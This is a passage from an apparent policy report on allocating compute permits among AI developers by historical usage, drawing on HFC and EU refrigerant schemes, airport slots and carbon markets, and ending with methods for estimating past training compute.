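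The choice of unit can matter as much as the choice of years. Suppose A did its 400 units of operations in the third year on old chips, at one unit per thousand chip-hours, and B did its 800 on chips four times as fast. A used 400,000 chip-hours and B used 200,000, so A's share is 33 percent in operations and 67 percent in chip-hours. Counting raw chip-hours favours companies with slow hardware, while counting raw operations favours those with the newest chips and those that compute with less precise numbers, since chips do more such operations per second.

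A compromise is to count hours in H100-equivalents, which corrects for differences in chip speed but still gives credit for time a chip spent waiting for data. Ideally, past usage would be measured in the same unit as the permits, so that it shows how many permits a company would need to repeat it. How accurately anyone can calculate past compute in that unit is a separate problem.

### The race for history

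Companies that expect a baseline have a reason to use more compute while it is still open. Let h be a company's usage in the baseline period, R the usage of everyone else, and C the cap. The total history H is h + R, and the company receives Ch/(h + R) permits a year. Differentiating with respect to h shows what one more unit of usage earns:

CR / (h + R)² = C(1 − s) / H,

where s is the company's share, h/H. The factor 1 − s appears because extra usage also increases the total and so dilutes the value of the company's other usage.

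In the example with the third year as the baseline, C is 1,000, H is 1,200 and A's share is one third. One more unit of usage earns A 0.56 permits a year. At an assumed permit price of 1, and if the regulator keeps the allocation for five years, that unit is worth about 2.8, ignoring interest. A would therefore gain by running a useless computation that cost less than 2.8 per unit. The extra unit is worth 1.4 to B, which has two thirds of the history, and 4.2 to a newcomer with almost no history. Small companies therefore have the strongest incentive per unit, although they have the fewest chips to act on it. A company that forged its usage history would earn the same amount per unit without needing any chips.

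The companies as a group gain nothing from this, because the cap is fixed. If A and B both increased their usage by half, their shares would stay the same. The formula also gives a rough upper limit on the waste. Suppose n equal companies use compute only to build up a history, each unit costs them c, and all the permits over the life of the allocation are worth V. The companies add usage until c = V(1 − 1/n)/H, so their total spending, cH, is V(1 − 1/n). Two companies would spend half the value of the permits, and five would spend 80 percent. Real companies have good uses for most of their compute, so the waste would be smaller.

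A shortage of chips would also limit the race, since a developer cannot double its hardware in a few months. But the developer could run idle chips for little more than the cost of electricity. It could also delay work that would make its models cheaper to run, or decide not to pause for safety testing. Nobody could easily tell these decisions apart from ordinary business decisions.

### A model of anticipated markets

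*Grandfathering with Anticipation* (Costello and Grainger, 2022), a working paper of the US National Bureau of Economic Research, sets out a general model of this race. It focuses on the time before a permit market opens, while economists usually study whether an allocation rule changes behaviour afterwards.

The model has two periods. In the first there is no regulation, and each company chooses its usage e. In the second, a permit market opens with probability ω (omega), and the company then receives free permits worth

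F + θe.

F is a fixed amount, and θ (theta) is what each unit of past usage adds. Grandfathering means a positive θ and no F. Equal shares mean a positive F with θ at zero, and in a full auction both are zero. Let π(e) be the company's profit from using e in the first period, which rises up to some level of usage and then falls, and let δ (delta) be the discount it applies to money in the second period. It makes the most by choosing e so that

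π′(e) = −δωθ.

If the company did not expect permits, it would increase its usage until one more unit added nothing to profit, so π′(e) = 0. When it expects grandfathering, it continues until the last unit reduces its profit by δωθ. Its usage is therefore higher than it would be with no prospect of regulation.

With the 2.8 from the example, a discount of 0.9 and even odds that the scheme happens, δωθ is 1.25. If A would otherwise stop at 400 units, and each unit beyond that loses it 0.025 more than the one before, A continues to about 450. (This treats θ as constant, as Costello and Grainger do. When companies divide a fixed cap, θ falls as total usage rises.) A scheme that legislators are only discussing can thus increase usage, even if it never becomes law.

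Costello and Grainger estimated the size of the effect by simulating a market in high-seas fishing rights, using satellite data on 4,898 vessels. They assumed fishers were certain the market would come. Compared with no regulation, the expectation of grandfathering cut profits by 50 percent, the stock of fish by 45 percent and the catch by 28 percent. The catch falls because early overfishing leaves fewer fish to catch later. These percentages do not carry over to compute, because using compute depletes no stock.

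Costello and Grainger's solution is "reverse-grandfathering", in which θ is negative. Each company receives a fixed number of permits minus a deduction for its past usage. If τ (tau) is the permit price under the best possible cap, setting θ to −τ/(δω) makes companies behave before the scheme starts as if they already had to pay for permits.

A deduction for past use can leave the heaviest users with a negative allocation. They would refuse it and buy all their permits on the market, and because they know this in advance, they have no reason to limit their use before the allocation. In the fishing simulation, the ideal deduction was $660 per ton, but every fisher refused the allocation when it included no fixed amount. The best rule that did not cost the regulator money combined a fixed $809,000 per vessel with a deduction of $300 per ton. It raised profits by 16 percent and the fish stock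 by 19 percent compared with no regulation. About 81 percent of the fishers preferred it to having no market. The other 19 percent were the most productive, and Costello and Grainger accept that they might be powerful enough to block it.

A reverse rule might give A and B 650 permits each, minus a quarter of the company's usage in the third year. A would receive 550 and B 450, although B uses twice as much compute, and B would certainly fight the proposal. The fixed amount would tempt companies to split into subsidiaries so that they could collect it more than once. Auditing would also get harder. Under grandfathering, a company hands over its records because they earn it permits, and the auditor looks for exaggeration. Under the reverse rule, a company would want to hide usage, and an auditor who checked every log it supplied could not be sure there were no others.

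### Closing the baseline before the announcement

The simpler remedy is to use only years that ended before companies knew that past usage would affect their permit allocations. In the law review article *Allocation and Uncertainty*, Nash calls this "retrospective allocation". Companies can't go back and raise their usage in those years to get more permits, though they can still lie about how much they used.

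An early cut-off puts companies that grew after it at a disadvantage. If the baseline for A and B closes at the end of the second year, A gets 667 permits and B gets 333, although B used twice as much as A in the third year. A company that started in the third year gets nothing. If compute use grows fourfold a year, even a short gap makes the baseline badly outdated. For example, a baseline that ended in 2025 would predate all three permit proposals of 2026, but if the scheme started in 2028, companies would by then be using about 64 times as much compute as in 2025.

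An early cut-off also protects companies that limit their compute use after it. Suppose A could have used 600 units in the third year but limited itself to 400 for safety reasons. With the third year as the baseline, it would receive 95 fewer permits a year. If the baseline ended a year earlier, it would lose none. But a company that showed the same restraint in the second year would still receive fewer permits for as long as the regulator kept that baseline, while a rival that wasted compute that year and economized later would have spare permits to sell.

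Costello and Grainger doubt that retrospective baselines still work. Permit markets are now so common that companies in unregulated industries can anticipate them, and often nobody measured usage in the years before a market was announced. Governments also ignore the advice to base permits on those years. The EU announced its carbon market in 2001 and gave out permits in 2005 based on emissions from 2001 to 2004, which may have led companies to emit more in the meantime.

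When companies do expect a retrospective baseline, *Allocation and Uncertainty* recommends criteria that vary at random within limits. A regulator could announce, for instance, that it would later draw the baseline year by lot from three candidates. Each unit of usage would then have a one-in-three chance of counting, and A's incentive to add usage would fall from 2.8 to about 0.9. But in a fast-growing industry, allocations would depend heavily on the draw. With the three years in the example, A's allocation could range from 333 to 909 permits, and legislators would have trouble explaining the result to the loser. The limits would have to be narrow, perhaps a draw between neighbouring quarters.

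### The American refrigerant scheme

The closest working precedent for allocation by past usage is the US scheme for hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases used as coolants in refrigerators and air conditioners. Under the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act (AIM Act) of December 2020, companies need tradable permits, called allowances, to produce or import them. The total allowed falls in steps, from 90 percent of a baseline through 2023 to 60 percent from 2024, 30 percent from 2029, 20 percent from 2034 and 15 percent from 2036.

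HFCs differ greatly in how much they warm the climate, so the EPA weights each gas by an "exchange value" to count them all in a single unit, much as H100-equivalents do for different chips. *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2021), the EPA rule that created the scheme, sets the baselines at 382.6 million tons in this unit for production and 303.9 million for consumption (roughly production plus imports minus exports).

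The EPA uses different years for different purposes. The national baseline is based on average HFC quantities from 2011 to 2013, plus small percentages of the 1989 quantities of two older groups of coolants. Each company's share is based on a longer period, 2011 to 2019. To receive permits in 2022 or 2023, a company also had to have been active in 2020, which excluded companies that had left the business, though the EPA considered exceptions for those that the pandemic had interrupted. Separating these decisions would help with compute too, because the years that give a sensible cap may not give fair shares.

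D.C. Circuit's *IGas Holdings, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), a ruling by a federal appeals court in Washington, goes through the calculation of shares. The EPA finds each company's three highest years between 2011 and 2019, which need not be consecutive, and averages them. It divides the average by the sum of all companies' averages and multiplies the result by the number of allowances in the general pool:

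allowances = pool × (company's average / sum of all averages).

A hypothetical importer whose three best years were 50, 60 and 70 units has an average of 60. If all companies' averages sum to 1,200, it receives 5 percent of the pool. Companies peak in different years, so their averages can sum to more than the industry ever used in one year. Dividing each average by the sum corrects for this.

For 2024 to 2028, the EPA kept the same formula and the same years, so a company with an unchanged share of the pool lost about a third of its allowances when the cap fell from 90 to 60 percent. The eligibility test changed to use later years. According to an EPA page on the 2024 allowances, a company qualified only if it had produced or imported HFCs in 2021 or 2022.

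A nine-year window suits an industry in which companies' sales rise and fall. For frontier compute, the same formula would nearly always select 2017, 2018 and 2019, and 2019 would account for most of the result.

The HFC allowances are tradable, with two limits that a designer of compute permits could copy or leave out. A company can use the allowances only in the calendar year for which they were issued (EPA, 2025), so it cannot bank them. The EPA also deducts an additional 5 percent of each transfer from the seller's balance, according to ACHR News' *EPA Issues HFC Refrigerant Allowances for 2022*. The deduction benefits the environment, but it also discourages trading, which makes the initial allocation matter more.

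### Newcomers in the refrigerant scheme

The formula gives nothing to a company without a history, so for 2022 the EPA held back 7.5 million tons, a little under 3 percent of consumption allowances. This set-aside was for new importers, for importers that should have qualified for ordinary allowances but that the EPA had not identified or verified in time, and for newly identified users in six applications that the Act favours, such as asthma inhalers and semiconductor manufacturing. Applicants had until 30 November 2021, less than two months after the rule appeared.

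ACHR News' *EPA Finalizes 2024-2028 HFC Allocation Rule* reports that from 2024 the EPA moved newcomers that had received set-aside allowances into the general pool, along with the companies that had a history. The EPA later set aside allowances for companies that use HFCs as inhaler propellants. It had received no applications by the deadline of 30 April 2026, so it divided these allowances among the general pool in proportion to existing holdings. A reserve that nobody claims therefore goes back to established companies. That may be sensible if newcomers do not need it, but it would be a problem if they had not heard of it or could not prepare an application in time.

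### Auditing and penalties

The EPA already had most of the history it needed because HFC companies had been reporting to its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. It supplemented those data with several rounds of enquiries to companies, but still had to make corrections. According to the EPA, the production baseline fell by 0.005 percent, from 382,554,619 to 382,535,439 tons, because companies had destroyed or chemically transformed more HFCs in 2011 to 2013 than the first figure reflected. The corrected figure applied from 2024. EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2023), which extended the formula to 2028, also amended the consumption baseline. A compute regulator that relied on companies' private logs would need a procedure for corrections from the start, since even an agency with a decade of mandatory reports had to revise its figures.

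To check current activity, the EPA requires recordkeeping, regular reports and third-party audits. It also publishes much of the quarterly data on HFC production and consumption, so that the public and competing companies can report violations. AI developers, who might already worry about revealing their plans through permit trades, would probably resist similar disclosure.

The 2021 rule also required companies to track every container with a QR code and to replace disposable cylinders with refillable ones. Trade associations sued, and the D.C. Circuit struck down both requirements in *Heating, Air Conditioning & Refrigeration Distributors International v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2023). The EPA had argued that its duty to "ensure" that the country stayed under the cap authorised additional measures. The majority replied that this part of the Act only covers how the EPA calculates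 the cap, and that Congress had provided other tools for enforcing it, including detailed auditing and reporting requirements. The cylinder rule's estimated cost, between $441 million and $2 billion, made the judges more sceptical that Congress had authorised it in passing. A compute regulator that wanted to inspect data centres or put monitoring devices on chips could lose in the same way if its statute only required it to enforce a cap.

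The EPA can penalize a company by retiring, revoking or withholding its allowances, or by banning it from receiving any in future, according to the EPA's page. These penalties are stronger than a fine that a company could treat as a cost of doing business, because a company without allowances can't legally produce or import HFCs. The EPA also doesn't have to prove how much a company gained by misreporting before it takes allowances away.

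The EPA has used these powers to revoke, withhold or retire several companies' allowances with effect from 30 September 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *EPA Caps HFCs for 2026 to Save the Planet, Business as Usual*, a summary of the notice for 2026. According to the summary, the EPA revoked a total of 1.07 million tons and redistributed them among other holders by market share. That is about 0.6 percent of a year's consumption cap. A revocation is not in itself evidence that a company falsified its history. Redistribution gives competitors a small financial interest in one another's violations, though for most of them the gain would be tiny.

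### The lawsuits over which years count

When the EPA prepared the rule for 2024 to 2028, it asked whether to add 2020 and 2021 to the years from which companies could pick their best three. IGas, an importer that supplies refrigerant for existing equipment, said it should, because that part of the market had grown and the older years favoured companies outside it. IGas was in the position of company B in the example, though its industry changed much more slowly.

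The EPA decided against the newer years because the pandemic and supply problems had made them unrepresentative, and because it had not checked their data as thoroughly. Changing the years would also have altered companies' shares and disrupted a market that had just adjusted to the scheme. In its proposal, the EPA had also raised the concern that companies that knew the AIM Act was coming or had passed might have stockpiled HFCs in 2020 and 2021 to build up a larger record for the allocation.

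The EPA's decision had support from a trade organisation whose members account for 70 percent of the heating, cooling and refrigeration equipment market by value. Two industry associations also defended the agency in court. Established companies could have supported the earlier years both because those years were a more reliable baseline and because the companies had larger shares in them.

IGas Holdings (2024) argued in its brief that the EPA had no evidence that stockpiling had distorted the 2020 data. It also argued that companies had the opportunity and incentive to stockpile long before Congress took an interest, and that averaging would deal with an unusual year. That early incentive is a problem for any retrospective baseline. The United States had already phased out two older groups of coolants with permits that followed market share, and in 2016 countries agreed to cut HFCs. Although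 the years 2011 to 2019 were less open to manipulation than 2020, a company that followed these events could have guessed that its imports in 2017 might one day earn it allowances.

In August 2025 the D.C. Circuit ruled for the EPA because it found two of the agency's reasons sufficient, that 2020 was unrepresentative and that a change would disrupt the market. IGas had itself called 2020 anomalous in its comments. The judges treated whether to reward companies that did well in an odd year as a policy choice for the EPA, and they did not require it to study how much each company's share would have changed. They expressly did not examine the arguments about stockpiling and data quality. The ruling shows that a US agency has wide discretion over baseline years if it gives sensible reasons, but it doesn't settle whether a suspected race to build up usage history would be enough on its own. According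 to the Climate Litigation Database, the court refused to rehear the case that September.

Another company, Choice Refrigerants, challenged the allocation itself. It argued that Congress had handed its lawmaking power to the EPA by giving the agency no guidance on who should receive allowances. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit refused to consider this argument because Choice had not raised it with the EPA first. In the 2025 case the court considered the argument and rejected it. The judges reasoned that Congress had modelled the AIM Act on the schemes for the two older groups of coolants, and that those schemes had allocated permits by market share.

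A law on compute permits would have no such predecessor to fill in what it left out. The judges also called the allocation of HFC allowances a technical issue within one industry, and noted that Congress must give more guidance when a decision affects the whole economy. Opponents could easily argue that compute permits affect the whole economy, so a statute would be safer if it named the allocation principle and set limits on the baseline years. These details could become more important, because Choice Refrigerants (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to hear the case and, if the AIM Act passes the test that the judges applied, to reconsider that test.

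## Reserves for newcomers and the phasing out of historical shares

A regulator that allocates permits by past usage can still limit the advantage this gives early entrants. It can reserve part of the cap for newcomers, take back permits that a company leaves unused, limit how many one company holds, or give past usage less weight each year. All four measures have drawbacks, and two have long been used in Europe, where companies learned to work around them.

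### The set-aside

Suppose the cap is 1,000 units and two incumbents have historical shares of 60 and 40 percent. If the regulator reserves 11 percent for newcomers, the incumbents receive 534 and 356 units instead of 600 and 400. If the newcomers can use only 50 of the 110 reserved units, the other 60 go unused unless the regulator sells them or returns them to the incumbents. If the newcomers need 220, the reserve covers only half. In a field that grows as fast as AI, a regulator will often misjudge how large the reserve should be.

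Gagelmann (2006), in *Innovation effects of tradable emission allowance schemes*, gives reasons why newcomers might need free permits, which they would not need if the independence property held in full. Incumbents could use the money that free permits save them to fight a price war, which a newcomer with less capital would lose. A newcomer that must buy permits at an uncertain price may also delay investing until the price is clearer.

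The regulator also has to decide how to divide the reserve among newcomers. *The Ten-Year Rule* (Åhman, Burtraw and colleagues, 2005) describes how governments did this when the EU carbon market opened. Most served applicants in the order they applied, which rewards whoever files fastest. The amount often depended on a forecast of the new plant's production, so applicants had a reason to exaggerate, and EU rules prevented governments from correcting the allocation before the next trading period. Åhman and colleagues prefer to multiply a plant's installed capacity by a standard rate of use. A compute regulator could do the same with a newcomer's chips, since counting chips is easier than checking a forecast of their use.

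### Shell companies in the European refrigerant scheme

Since 2015, the EU has limited sales of HFCs, the refrigerants that the AIM Act covers in the United States, by giving producers and importers free annual quotas. Most of the total goes to incumbents according to each company's reference value. A reserve, initially 11 percent of the total, goes to companies that declare a need for it. Only newcomers could apply at first, but incumbents have also been able to since 2018. The Commission sets new reference values every three years, so newcomers gradually become incumbents with their own historical shares.

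The quotas made HFCs scarce, and by early 2018 the prices of the most heavily restricted gases were 6 to 13 times their 2015 level. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) puts the average price increase for gas distributors from 2015 to 2019 at about €8 per ton of CO2 equivalent. A free quota of 10,000 tons was therefore worth roughly €80,000 a year. At first, a company needed little more than a VAT number to register.

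The number of bulk importers rose more than twentyfold between 2012 and 2019, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation and impact assessment for amending Regulation (EU) No 517/2014* (2021). Some owners had registered several companies to collect several shares. Many quota holders had no apparent link to the gas trade, and some were mailbox companies registered at the same address. If ten newcomers share a reserve of 100 units equally and one of them registers ten more companies, that newcomer gets 55 units instead of 10, and the other nine get 5 each.

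The splitting also weakened the audits. Companies below 10,000 tons did not need independent verification of their reports, and by 2019 the typical share of the reserve had fallen below that threshold. In 2021, 78 percent of quota holders were exempt, and they accounted for 12.6 percent of the reported amounts. A compute regulator that audits only large users would have the same problem unless it added up the usage of all companies with the same owner.

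The EU has tightened the rules twice. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/661* (2019) set rules for companies with the same beneficial owner (the person who ultimately controls them) and allowed registrations to be refused or cancelled. The number of quota holders fell by about a third, to around 2,000, but by then many newcomers had become incumbents. The European Commission's decision ahead of the 2021 quotas listed 1,386 companies, according to the trade publication Refindustry.

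A new regulation, introduced in 2024, allows only one registered company per address and counts companies with the same owner as one for quotas and reference values, according to guidance from the Croatian Ministry of Environmental Protection and Green Transition. It also introduced a fee for quotas, which WiseTech Academy's *EU strengthens controls of fluorinated gases in international trade operations* lists as €3 per ton of CO2 equivalent. If a quota is still worth €8 a ton, a speculator who pays the fee keeps €5, so the ownership rules probably matter more than the fee. An auction would have removed the whole gain, but the Commission had rejected one because it expected companies seeking a larger market share to bid highest and feared that non-EU companies might buy all the quotas.

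### Airport slots and the duty to use them

A reserve needs a supply of permits. At congested European airports, the permits are slots, which are rights to take off or land at a certain time, and the supply comes partly from airlines that don't use theirs. An airline that uses a slot at least 80 percent of the time in a season can keep it for the same season next year, and can renew it this way indefinitely. Otherwise the slot goes into a pool with any newly created slots. Newcomers have priority for half of the pool.

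ACI Europe, the airports' association, considers it "highly doubtful" that the priority for newcomers has lowered barriers to entry. The association has an interest in the matter, since airports and airlines often disagree about slots, but the arithmetic supports its view. If an airport has 1,000 slots and airlines give up 2 percent of them a year, newcomers have priority for 10 of those 20. The definition of a newcomer has also been narrow. Under the 2011 rules, one way for an airline to qualify was to hold fewer than five slots at the airport that day, including the one it requested. An airline that grew large enough to compete seriously with the incumbents would lose its priority.

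The threshold also gives airlines a reason to fly when they have few passengers. Airlines face no restrictions on how they use a slot, such as the type of aircraft (Florence School of Regulation, 2019), so a small plane protects a slot as well as a large one. In 2011 the Commission proposed raising the threshold to 85 percent. In *Slot Allocation at EU Airports (Regulation)*, Reichert (2014) expected this to make better use of airports and help newcomers, but to reduce airlines' flexibility and ability to plan. The higher threshold would also have made more nearly empty flights worth running.

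Wasted computation would be cheaper than wasted flights and harder to spot. Suppose a company has permits for 100 units a year but needs only 70, and would permanently lose its unused permits if it used less than 80. It can run 10 units of pointless training and keep all 100. Germany had a similar rule in its first plan for the EU carbon market. If a plant's emissions fell below 60 percent of their past average, the government cut its permits in proportion to the fall in its capacity use. Åhman and colleagues warn that such a rule, applied strictly, would punish plants that switched to cleaner fuel. Applied to compute, it could punish a developer that found a more efficient way to train its models.

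A regulator can avoid most of this by counting a sale as use. The company in the example would then sell 30 permits and lose nothing. If unsold permits also expire at the end of the year, the company can't hoard them for long and has no reason to run pointless jobs. It could still let a few expire each year to keep them from a rival, but it would forgo the money from selling them.

### Limits on holdings

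A holding limit caps the share of permits that one company may own. In the earlier foreclosure example, a limit of 60 percent would have stopped A from buying B's permits to keep C out of the market, but it would not have made A sell any of its own.

Gagelmann explains that hoarding is easier when permits cover several years or companies can save them without limit. It is also easier when a few companies account for most of the usage, as in frontier AI. But a strict limit on holdings can keep permits from the company that would use them best. Suppose a company that already holds the maximum, 40 percent of a 1,000-unit cap, would pay 8 each for another 100 units, and the next buyer values them at 5 each. The limit then wastes 300 in value. It might also rule out the largest training runs, which some regulators would consider an advantage.

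The regulator could instead limit only the permits a company holds beyond its recent use. This would discourage hoarding without stopping a large developer from running its models, though a company planning a big run would need an exemption while it collected permits. Either limit has to cover subsidiaries and contracts that give a company control over someone else's permits. Neither limit would help if several companies, each under the limit, all refused to sell.

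### A historical share that falls each year

The regulator can also let history matter less over time. It divides a free pool by historical share and auctions the rest of the cap, and each year the free pool shrinks. If s is a company's historical share, C the cap and t the number of years since the start, a five-year phase-out gives the company

free permits = s × C × (1 − t/5).

The table applies this to an invented company with a 40 percent share, once with a constant cap of 1,000 units and once with a cap that doubles every year.

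| Years since start | Free pool as share of cap | Free permits, constant cap | Free permits, doubling cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 80% | 320 | 640 |
| 2 | 60% | 240 | 960 |
| 3 | 40% | 160 | 1,280 |
| 4 | 20% | 80 | 1,280 |
| 5 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

With a constant cap, the company receives 1,200 free permits in all. If it keeps using 400 units a year, it has to buy 80 permits in year one and all 400 from year five. A company without a history has to buy all its permits from the start, which puts it at a disadvantage that shrinks to nothing over five years.

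If the cap keeps doubling, the free allotment more than triples before it disappears. The company would then lose 1,280 free permits in a single year and would lobby for a delay. A regulator that expects the cap to grow should set the free pool as a falling number of permits, such as 1,000, 800, then 600, and auction all the permits added as the cap grows.

A phase-out also gives companies less reason to build up a usage history. In the earlier two-company example, an extra unit of usage in the baseline year earned company A permits worth 2.8 over five years. If the free pool shrinks by a fifth of the cap each year, the same unit earns permits worth 1.7.

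The case for compensating companies also weakens with time. Åhman and colleagues point out that power plants and factories typically lose between 3 and 15 percent of their value a year, so the investment that free permits protect gradually disappears. AI chips probably lose value faster, which would justify a shorter phase-out than in heavy industry. But legislators tend to choose long phase-outs. The original version of the Bush administration's "Clear Skies" plan for power plant pollution would have taken 50 years to reach full auctioning. The National Commission on Energy Policy, an American advisory group, proposed auctioning 5 percent of greenhouse gas permits for three years and raising the share to 10 percent over the following ten years.

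### The ten-year rule

Åhman and colleagues designed a different way to reduce the weight of history, mainly to deal with plant closures and openings. In the first years of the EU carbon market, most governments took permits away from plants that closed, and all 25 reserved free permits for new plants.

Åhman and colleagues use cost estimates from a model of American power plants to show how taking away a plant's free permits when it closes can keep the wrong plant open. An old coal plant costs €28 per megawatt-hour to run and needs permits worth about €20, for a total of €48. A gas plant costs €32 plus about €10 in permits, for a total of €42. An owner who has to close one of them should close the coal plant. But if a plant loses its free permits when it closes, the owner has none left over to sell, so the owner compares only the running costs of €28 and €32 and closes the gas plant.

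Free permits can distort the choice between new plants too. A new wind farm costs €41 per megawatt-hour and needs no permits. A new gas plant costs €46, including €7 for permits. If the reserve supplies those permits free, the builder pays €39 and chooses gas. A compute reserve that gave newcomers free permits for all the compute they expected to use would likewise favour the ones with the most wasteful methods.

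On efficiency grounds, closed plants should keep their permits, and new plants should generally get none. Under this approach, all the free permits could eventually go to owners of plants that no longer operate. Few voters would accept this approach for long. Åhman and colleagues imagine them asking, "Why give allowances to somebody who doesn't need them?" A 2005 American rule would have continued to award sulphur dioxide permits for decades based on how much fuel plants burned between 1985 and 1987.

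Under the ten-year rule, a plant's permits depend on its activity ten years earlier. For example, a government might base permits on average activity in 2000 to 2002 through 2011, use 2001 to 2003 for the 2012 permits, and then move the period forward by one year each year. A plant that closes keeps receiving permits for about ten years. A new plant draws on the reserve for ten years and then receives permits based on its own past activity.

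The delay is meant to keep companies from changing their behaviour to earn permits. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a permit that arrives in ten years is worth about 60 percent less than one today, so extra activity earns much less than under a rule that updates allocations every year. Åhman and colleagues also suggest a second ten-year transition, from free permits to auctions.

A ten-year delay is far too long for AI. If compute use grows fourfold a year, the industry uses about a million times as much after ten years, and many of its leading companies may be new. A two-year delay would keep the record more current, but at the same discount rate it would reduce the reward for extra usage by only 17 percent. Growth in the cap also weakens the delay's effect. If the cap quadruples every year, a share of the usage two years ago brings 16 times as many permits as it would have brought then.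 Unless the price per permit falls just as fast, a longer delay makes extra usage more rewarding. A fixed baseline with a falling free pool avoids this, because usage after the baseline period earns no permits.

### Closures, mergers and moves

An AI laboratory that closes should keep its free permits for the rest of the phase-out. If closing meant losing them, its owners would keep a few servers running to avoid the loss. Germany's plan counted a plant as closed only when its emissions fell below 10 percent of their past average. Under a similar rule, a laboratory could run at a low level for years and still count as open, though it would lose some permits if Germany's separate rule for plants below 60 percent also applied. With a five-year phase-out, the public cost of letting a closed laboratory keep its permits is limited, and its creditors would probably sell them to someone who needs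 them.

When two laboratories merge, the regulator should add their historical shares together rather than recalculate a share from their combined record. Suppose one used 300 units in the first of two baseline years and none in the second, and the other did the reverse. If the regulator counts only the best year, each laboratory has a record of 300 units. Their combined record is also 300 units in each year, so recalculating would cut their joint allocation by half or nearly half. Adding the shares might put the merged company over a holding limit. With shares of 30 and 25 percent and a limit of 40 percent, it would have to sell permits for 15 percent of the cap.

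An incumbent might also buy a newcomer to get the permits it received from the reserve. At European airports, airlines must wait two years before transferring slots they received as newcomers, which guards against this kind of trade. A compute regulator would have to apply a similar ban to sales of the company as well as the permits.

A laboratory that moves to another country receives two allocations for the same work if the old country lets it keep its permits and the new one gives it more from a reserve. It can then sell the old permits to another company, so computing in the old country stays at the cap while the laboratory adds to the total abroad. Cancelling the old permits prevents this but gives the laboratory a reason to stay even if it would be more productive abroad. Germany let a company transfer a closed plant's permits to a new plant only if the new plant was in Germany, made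 comparable products and, normally, opened within three months.

Åhman and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma. Each government wants to keep its own plants and attract new ones, so each penalizes closure and rewards entry, though all would do better with common rules. Åhman and colleagues recommend that the EU set the rules centrally. Governments that cap compute separately have no central authority to do this, and a laboratory can move its training to a foreign data centre more easily than a steelmaker can move a plant.

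### Spin-offs and rented compute

Suppose a team that accounted for 150 of a laboratory's 400 units of past usage leaves to form a new company. If the new company claims the 150 and the laboratory still claims all 400, the regulator counts 150 units twice, which reduces everyone else's share. The regulator should require the two to agree on how to divide the 400 before it accepts either claim. The laboratory might prefer to keep the whole record and let the new company apply to the reserve as a newcomer. The EU's rule on common ownership would prevent this if the laboratory still controlled the new company. It might not if the laboratory held only a minority stake but supplied all of the new company's chips and could take back its models, so the regulator would need to check contracts as well as shareholdings.

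If a newcomer rented all its compute during the baseline period, say 50 units, both it and its cloud provider could produce records of that usage and claim permits for it. Giving the permits to the provider would be simpler, because there are fewer providers than customers. But the European refrigerant scheme suggests that providers would gain from free permits and that their customers would probably pay for them through higher rents. Under that scheme, gas producers and importers received free quotas and sold gas at higher prices, while importers of air conditioners and other equipment already filled with gas had to buy the right to use part of someone's quota.

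It would be fairer to credit usage to the company that decided what to run, which is also the one that would need permits to continue. If that company started after the baseline period, it has to rely on the reserve, but it owns no chips that a regulator could count. The regulator could accept a signed rental contract instead, but a company might sign one only to qualify and cancel it once the permits arrive. To prevent this, the regulator could release the permits month by month as the rented chips are used, so that a contract for idle chips would earn no permits.

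## Measuring past training compute and past capability

To divide permits by past usage, a regulator needs a figure for the compute each developer used in the baseline period. Developers usually estimate this figure from either the size of the model and its training data or the number of chips and how long they ran, rather than counting operations directly. Either method is precise enough to distinguish a large training run from a small one, but dividing permits takes more precision. There is also no settled rule for which computations to include. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, published figures typically cover only the final run of pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, and leave out earlier test runs and later fine-tuning.

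### Counting from the model

For a language model, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × P × D,

where C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processed in training. The 6 comes from the arithmetic for a single token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A finished model only has to make the predictions, so inference costs about 2 × P per token.

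Many recent models are sparse, so each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, P should be the number of active parameters. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token. With 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Mistakenly using all the parameters would give 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 21 times the correct figure. For Trinity Large, a sparse model listed in *UberWeb* (2026) with 13 billion active parameters out of 400 billion, the same mistake would multiply the result by 31.

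The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the same text. NVIDIA puts the training arithmetic for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per 8,192-token sequence, about 9 percent more than the formula gives. The difference grows with longer sequences.

### Counting from the hardware

The other estimate is

C = N × L × H × U.

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilization. If the number of chips changed during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period and adds the results.

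*EngGPT2* (2026) applies this method to each phase of training a small model. Pretraining took about 235,000 hours on A100 chips at an average utilization of about 21 percent. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second, so the total was about 5.5 × 10²² FLOP. Later fine-tuning added 4,000 chip-hours but only 3.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which implies a utilization of about 8 percent, so each chip-hour contributed well under half as many operations as in pretraining.

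Utilization is the weak point of this method because it is an estimate. NVIDIA calculates it by dividing the number of operations the model needs by the time taken, the number of chips and their peak speed. If a developer calculates utilization using 6 × P × D as the number of operations, then puts it into the hardware formula, the result is just the original 6 × P × D estimate, so the agreement between the two methods is not evidence that the estimate is right. An auditor can learn more from the chip-hours alone, by calculating what utilization the developer's claim would require and checking whether any real run achieves it.

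### One run calculated both ways

Apertus is a Swiss model whose developers published most of the data this check needs. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so the model-based formula gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Apertus* (2025) gives a slightly higher estimate, 6.74 × 10²⁴. The main run used around 6 million chip-hours, on chips with about the same peak speed as an H100, which is 989 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers. At that speed the chips could have done 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so the higher estimate implies 32 percent utilization.

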